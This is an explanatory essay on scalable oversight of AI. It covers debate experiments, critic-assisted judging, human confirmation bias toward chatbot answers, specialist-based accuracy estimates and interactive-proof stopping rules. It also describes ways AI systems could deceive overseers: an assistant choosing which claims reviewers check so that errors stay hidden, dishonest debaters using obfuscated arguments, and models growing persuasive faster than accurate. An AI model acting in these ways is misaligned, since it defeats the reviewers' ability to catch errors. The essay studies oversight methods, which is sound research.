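An AI assistant that chooses what a reviewer reads can hide errors as easily as reveal them. If the chatbot that wrote the painkiller reply also picks the five claims the reviewer looks up, it can pick five true ones. Debate is a proposal to avoid this by giving the choice to two AI systems with opposite interests. One defends the reply. The other, the critic, gains if the reviewer rejects it, so it has reason to point out the sentence with the false dose. In Xing's terms, the critic raises the attention multiplier, because an error that reviewers would have overlooked now affects their decision.

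Even an imperfect critic can save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose half of all replies are flawed, and the critic points to a real error in 80% of the flawed ones. If a reviewer checks only the claim the critic points to and finds it true, they can be 83% confident that the reply is reliable. They would need to check 22 randomly chosen claims to be equally confident.

### Two players and a hidden digit

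Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. The researchers trained it on pixels drawn at random from the digit's strokes. Two players saw the whole picture. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing stroke pixels to the judge. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on a picture only if it beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game.

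| Pixels shown | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy when the liar need not name a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Lying is hard in this game because neither player can fake a pixel. If the picture shows a 7 and the liar claims it is a 0, the liar can reveal only pixels from the 7. Some of them, such as those in the top bar, would also fit a 0, but the honest player can respond with a pixel from the middle of the picture, where a 0 is empty. The liar also has to name a digit at the start and stick to it. In the last column, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed, and the judge's accuracy falls sharply.

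Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The judge often accepted a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think these lies worked because the rules allowed players to reveal only stroke pixels. Otherwise, an honest player could have refuted a false claim of 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. A critic of the painkiller reply faces a similar problem if the reply omits a warning. There is no false sentence to point to, so the critic needs a way to show the reviewer that something is missing.

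The players in this experiment chose their moves by searching thousands of continuations, with full access to the judge, so they played close to perfectly. In a debate about text, a debater can also make false statements, and the other side has to expose them.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A debate can be short because the two sides pursue only the point they disagree on. Suppose an agent reports the result of a fifty-step calculation and a critic disagrees. The agent states its intermediate result after step 25, and the critic says which half contains the mistake. They keep halving the disputed part, and after at most six rounds they disagree about a single step, which the reviewer can check. This works only if each step has one definite result, so it doesn't work for processes that involve chance.

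Irving and colleagues express the general idea in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. If one adviser presents evidence and a fast judge checks it, the judge can settle any question in the class NP. If two perfect debaters alternate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes the question of who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. An amateur can judge such a debate by checking the rules and counting the score at the end, without understanding good play.

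The proof assumes the honest debater can find the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, a problem researchers identified and named in 2020. The dishonest debater makes a long, complicated argument that the honest debater can't rebut briefly. In the fifty-step example, the critic might be sure the result is wrong but unable to say which half contains the mistake.

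### Tests with language models

The design of early tests with language models somewhat favored debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about texts that they couldn't read but the debaters could. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 88% with debate, and 78% with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help, 76% with debate, and 54% with consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, and debate again beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned an answer at random. But on two-answer questions, a consultant assigned a random answer argues for the wrong one half the time. An ordinary chatbot argues for the answer it prefers, and is usually wrong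 less often.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. The judge, a weaker AI, saw the whole problem, and the proposer argued for its own solution. A critic then said whether it agreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

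They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for incorrect solutions combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with the share of its "incorrect" verdicts that are right. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 score for correct solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (percentage points) |
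|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In training, approving a wrong solution is often more harmful than rejecting a correct one.

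Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less once a critic had spoken. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts examined. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides claimed. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

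A single critique was as useful as a whole debate. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange. A developer could therefore save money by using one critique per solution, after first testing whether the critic beats the judge on problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

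In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an earlier test in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible, and debate made this more likely. The later design may avoid some of this problem because its critic assesses the proposer's solution instead of offering a rival one.

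These tests measure how accurately a judge labels answers, not what happens to a model that trains on the labels. *debate with self play best of n optimization* notes that little research has used debate as a training reward, and raises the concern that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

### When people research a wrong answer

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' tests were AI models, and people have benefited less from simple forms of assistance. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated the probability that each of a question's two possible answers was right. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online without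 AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

The guidance didn't make participants more accurate. Those who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They commonly explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

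Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lower the log odds they gave to wrong answers, even though they could reasonably become somewhat more confident after a search that found no contradiction. Suppose a participant starts at 75%, and research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. In seven out of ten cases where the answer is wrong, the participant finds nothing and should move up to 81%, a gain of 0.36 in log odds. In the other three, the participant should drop to the bottom of the scale. If the bottom is 1%, the drop is 5.7, and the average change across all ten cases is a loss of about 1.5. The participants' average went up instead, so they were reading too much into what they found or failed to find.

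Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before researching. A comparison group that did the research first would show how much of the overconfidence came from seeing the answer.

The guidance was also weak. When GPT-4 had answered a question wrongly, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The same model had written both the answers and the guidance, so it was probably poor at locating the errors in its answers.

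Showing people both sides may work better. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people (*Confirmation bias*; described more fully in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to a chatbot. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the chatbot alone. The difference between the two groups of participants was not statistically significant. On the questions the chatbot got wrong, though, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs a further test. Participants who read both arguments also gave slightly less accurate probabilities overall.

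An influential 2022 experiment had seemed more promising. Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that correct answers to factual questions came from shorter conversations (4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers). They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit will disappear once chatbots know everything their reviewers know.

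Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading AI model arguing for its preferred answer. They also stress that their negative results concern simple forms of assistance and are weak evidence about full debates.

### Experts who each rule out one answer

Reviewers who don't know enough to judge a whole answer may still know that it isn't in their field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often a model is right.

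Suppose a chatbot chooses among four causes of a patient's back pain: a strained muscle, a kidney stone, a spinal infection and a bulging aorta. For each patient, the developer picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the cause lies in that specialist's field. If the urologist says it isn't a kidney stone, the developer still doesn't know which of the other three causes is right.

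Let K be the number of options, A the chatbot's accuracy, and q the share of these cases in which the chatbot didn't choose the option the specialist ruled out. A correct answer is never the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the one ruled out, so it escapes with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

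A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If the chatbot avoids the ruled-out option in 90% of cases, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answer for any of the cases.

Each of these labels carries less information than an ordinary label, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Specialists sometimes say "yes", which identifies the right answer. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one.

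The formula also magnifies mistakes. If specialists wrongly rule out the true cause in 2% of these cases, the estimate in the example falls from 70% to about 66%. A cause that isn't on the list leads to a larger error. Suppose every patient has a pinched nerve, which isn't listed. All four specialists correctly say "no", and the chatbot avoids the ruled-out option in 75% of cases by chance. The formula then estimates the chatbot's accuracy at 25%, although it is never right.

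Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists with datasets that had known answers. For medical abstracts sorted by disease, the ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. For financial reports from 16 industries, they gave 26.6%, compared with 21.7%, and the estimates varied more between runs. The researchers also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to combine AI models, and the resulting designs beat those made by hand. Part of that gain may come from the search itself, since the hand-made designs weren't improved by one.

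Like random claim checks, this method is better for measuring a model than for approving its individual answers. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time and a specialist rules out an option the chatbot didn't choose, the chance that its answer is right rises only to 78%.

### Small checks with a stopping rule

A reviewer who has to approve or reject one output needs to know when to stop checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a stopping rule based on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

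In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The organiser then draws one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random draw finds a broken one with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a faulty schedule passes with probability at most

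p = 1 − c/J

The organiser keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/p. The organiser accepts the schedule if the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a faulty schedule, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

Suppose the schedule is faulty and δ is 5%, so the organiser accepts at a score of 20. At each check, the score is divided by p with probability at most p, and otherwise falls to zero. The average score therefore never rises above its starting value of 1. If the score had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, an organiser who stopped there would have an average score above 1, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore holds however the AI adapts its answers, even if the number of checks isn't fixed in advance.

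The organiser can also follow up suspicions, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check from the full list. With ten requirements and no mistakes by the organiser, 29 passed random checks are enough for δ = 5%. If each round has only a 50% chance of being random, the guarantee requires 59 passed rounds, because the follow-up questions don't count towards it.

Long lists make the rule impractical. If the organiser is right 90% of the time, a list of ten requirements takes 32 checks, and a list of 100 takes 332. Random draws often repeat requirements, so checking the whole list of 100 twice would be quicker. That takes 200 checks and would miss a single conflict only 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. The rule also rejects a sound schedule if the organiser mistakenly fails it on even one check. With 32 checks at 90% accuracy, the rule guarantees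 only a 3% chance of accepting a sound schedule.

The rule is more useful when each small check has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, someone can check that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. In their model, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3% with the five tests and 6.2% with the full multiplication, so only the five tests meet a 5% target. But these figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If the full multiplication is half as hard as they assumed, its upper limit falls to 3.4%.

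Zhang and colleagues have not tested the rule on people, but they ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without random checks or an evidence score. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6–9% of the time. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers. That would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critique is useful only when it adds something the judge can verify.

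### Parts that still need judgement

Both debate and small checks assume that a large question breaks down into parts that someone can answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes the close link between debate and factored cognition, in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks of manageable length. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that some questions are hard to break into such parts. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI model is safe. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to that next model. Experts could disagree about this, and they would have no reference to check their answers against.

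Some evidence suggests that smaller parts can be hard to judge too. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question is still useful if people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they consider how often this is true of safety research an open question.

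Combining the parts is difficult even when each judgement is sound, because errors can have a common cause. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false in a way that makes them all misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%.

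Irving and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. In a normal debate, a critic can win by refuting a single point, which is unfair when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that a critic can attack it only if the stated confidence is too high. In the example, though, 80% confidence in each study is right, and the mistake comes from treating the studies as independent. A critic could point to the shared theory, but the judge would still have to decide how likely that theory is to be false.

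The painkiller reply could have the same problem if the chatbot, the critic and the reviewer all rely on a drug database that gives the wrong maximum dose. The reviewer could find the error in three minutes by checking a reference book compiled from other sources.
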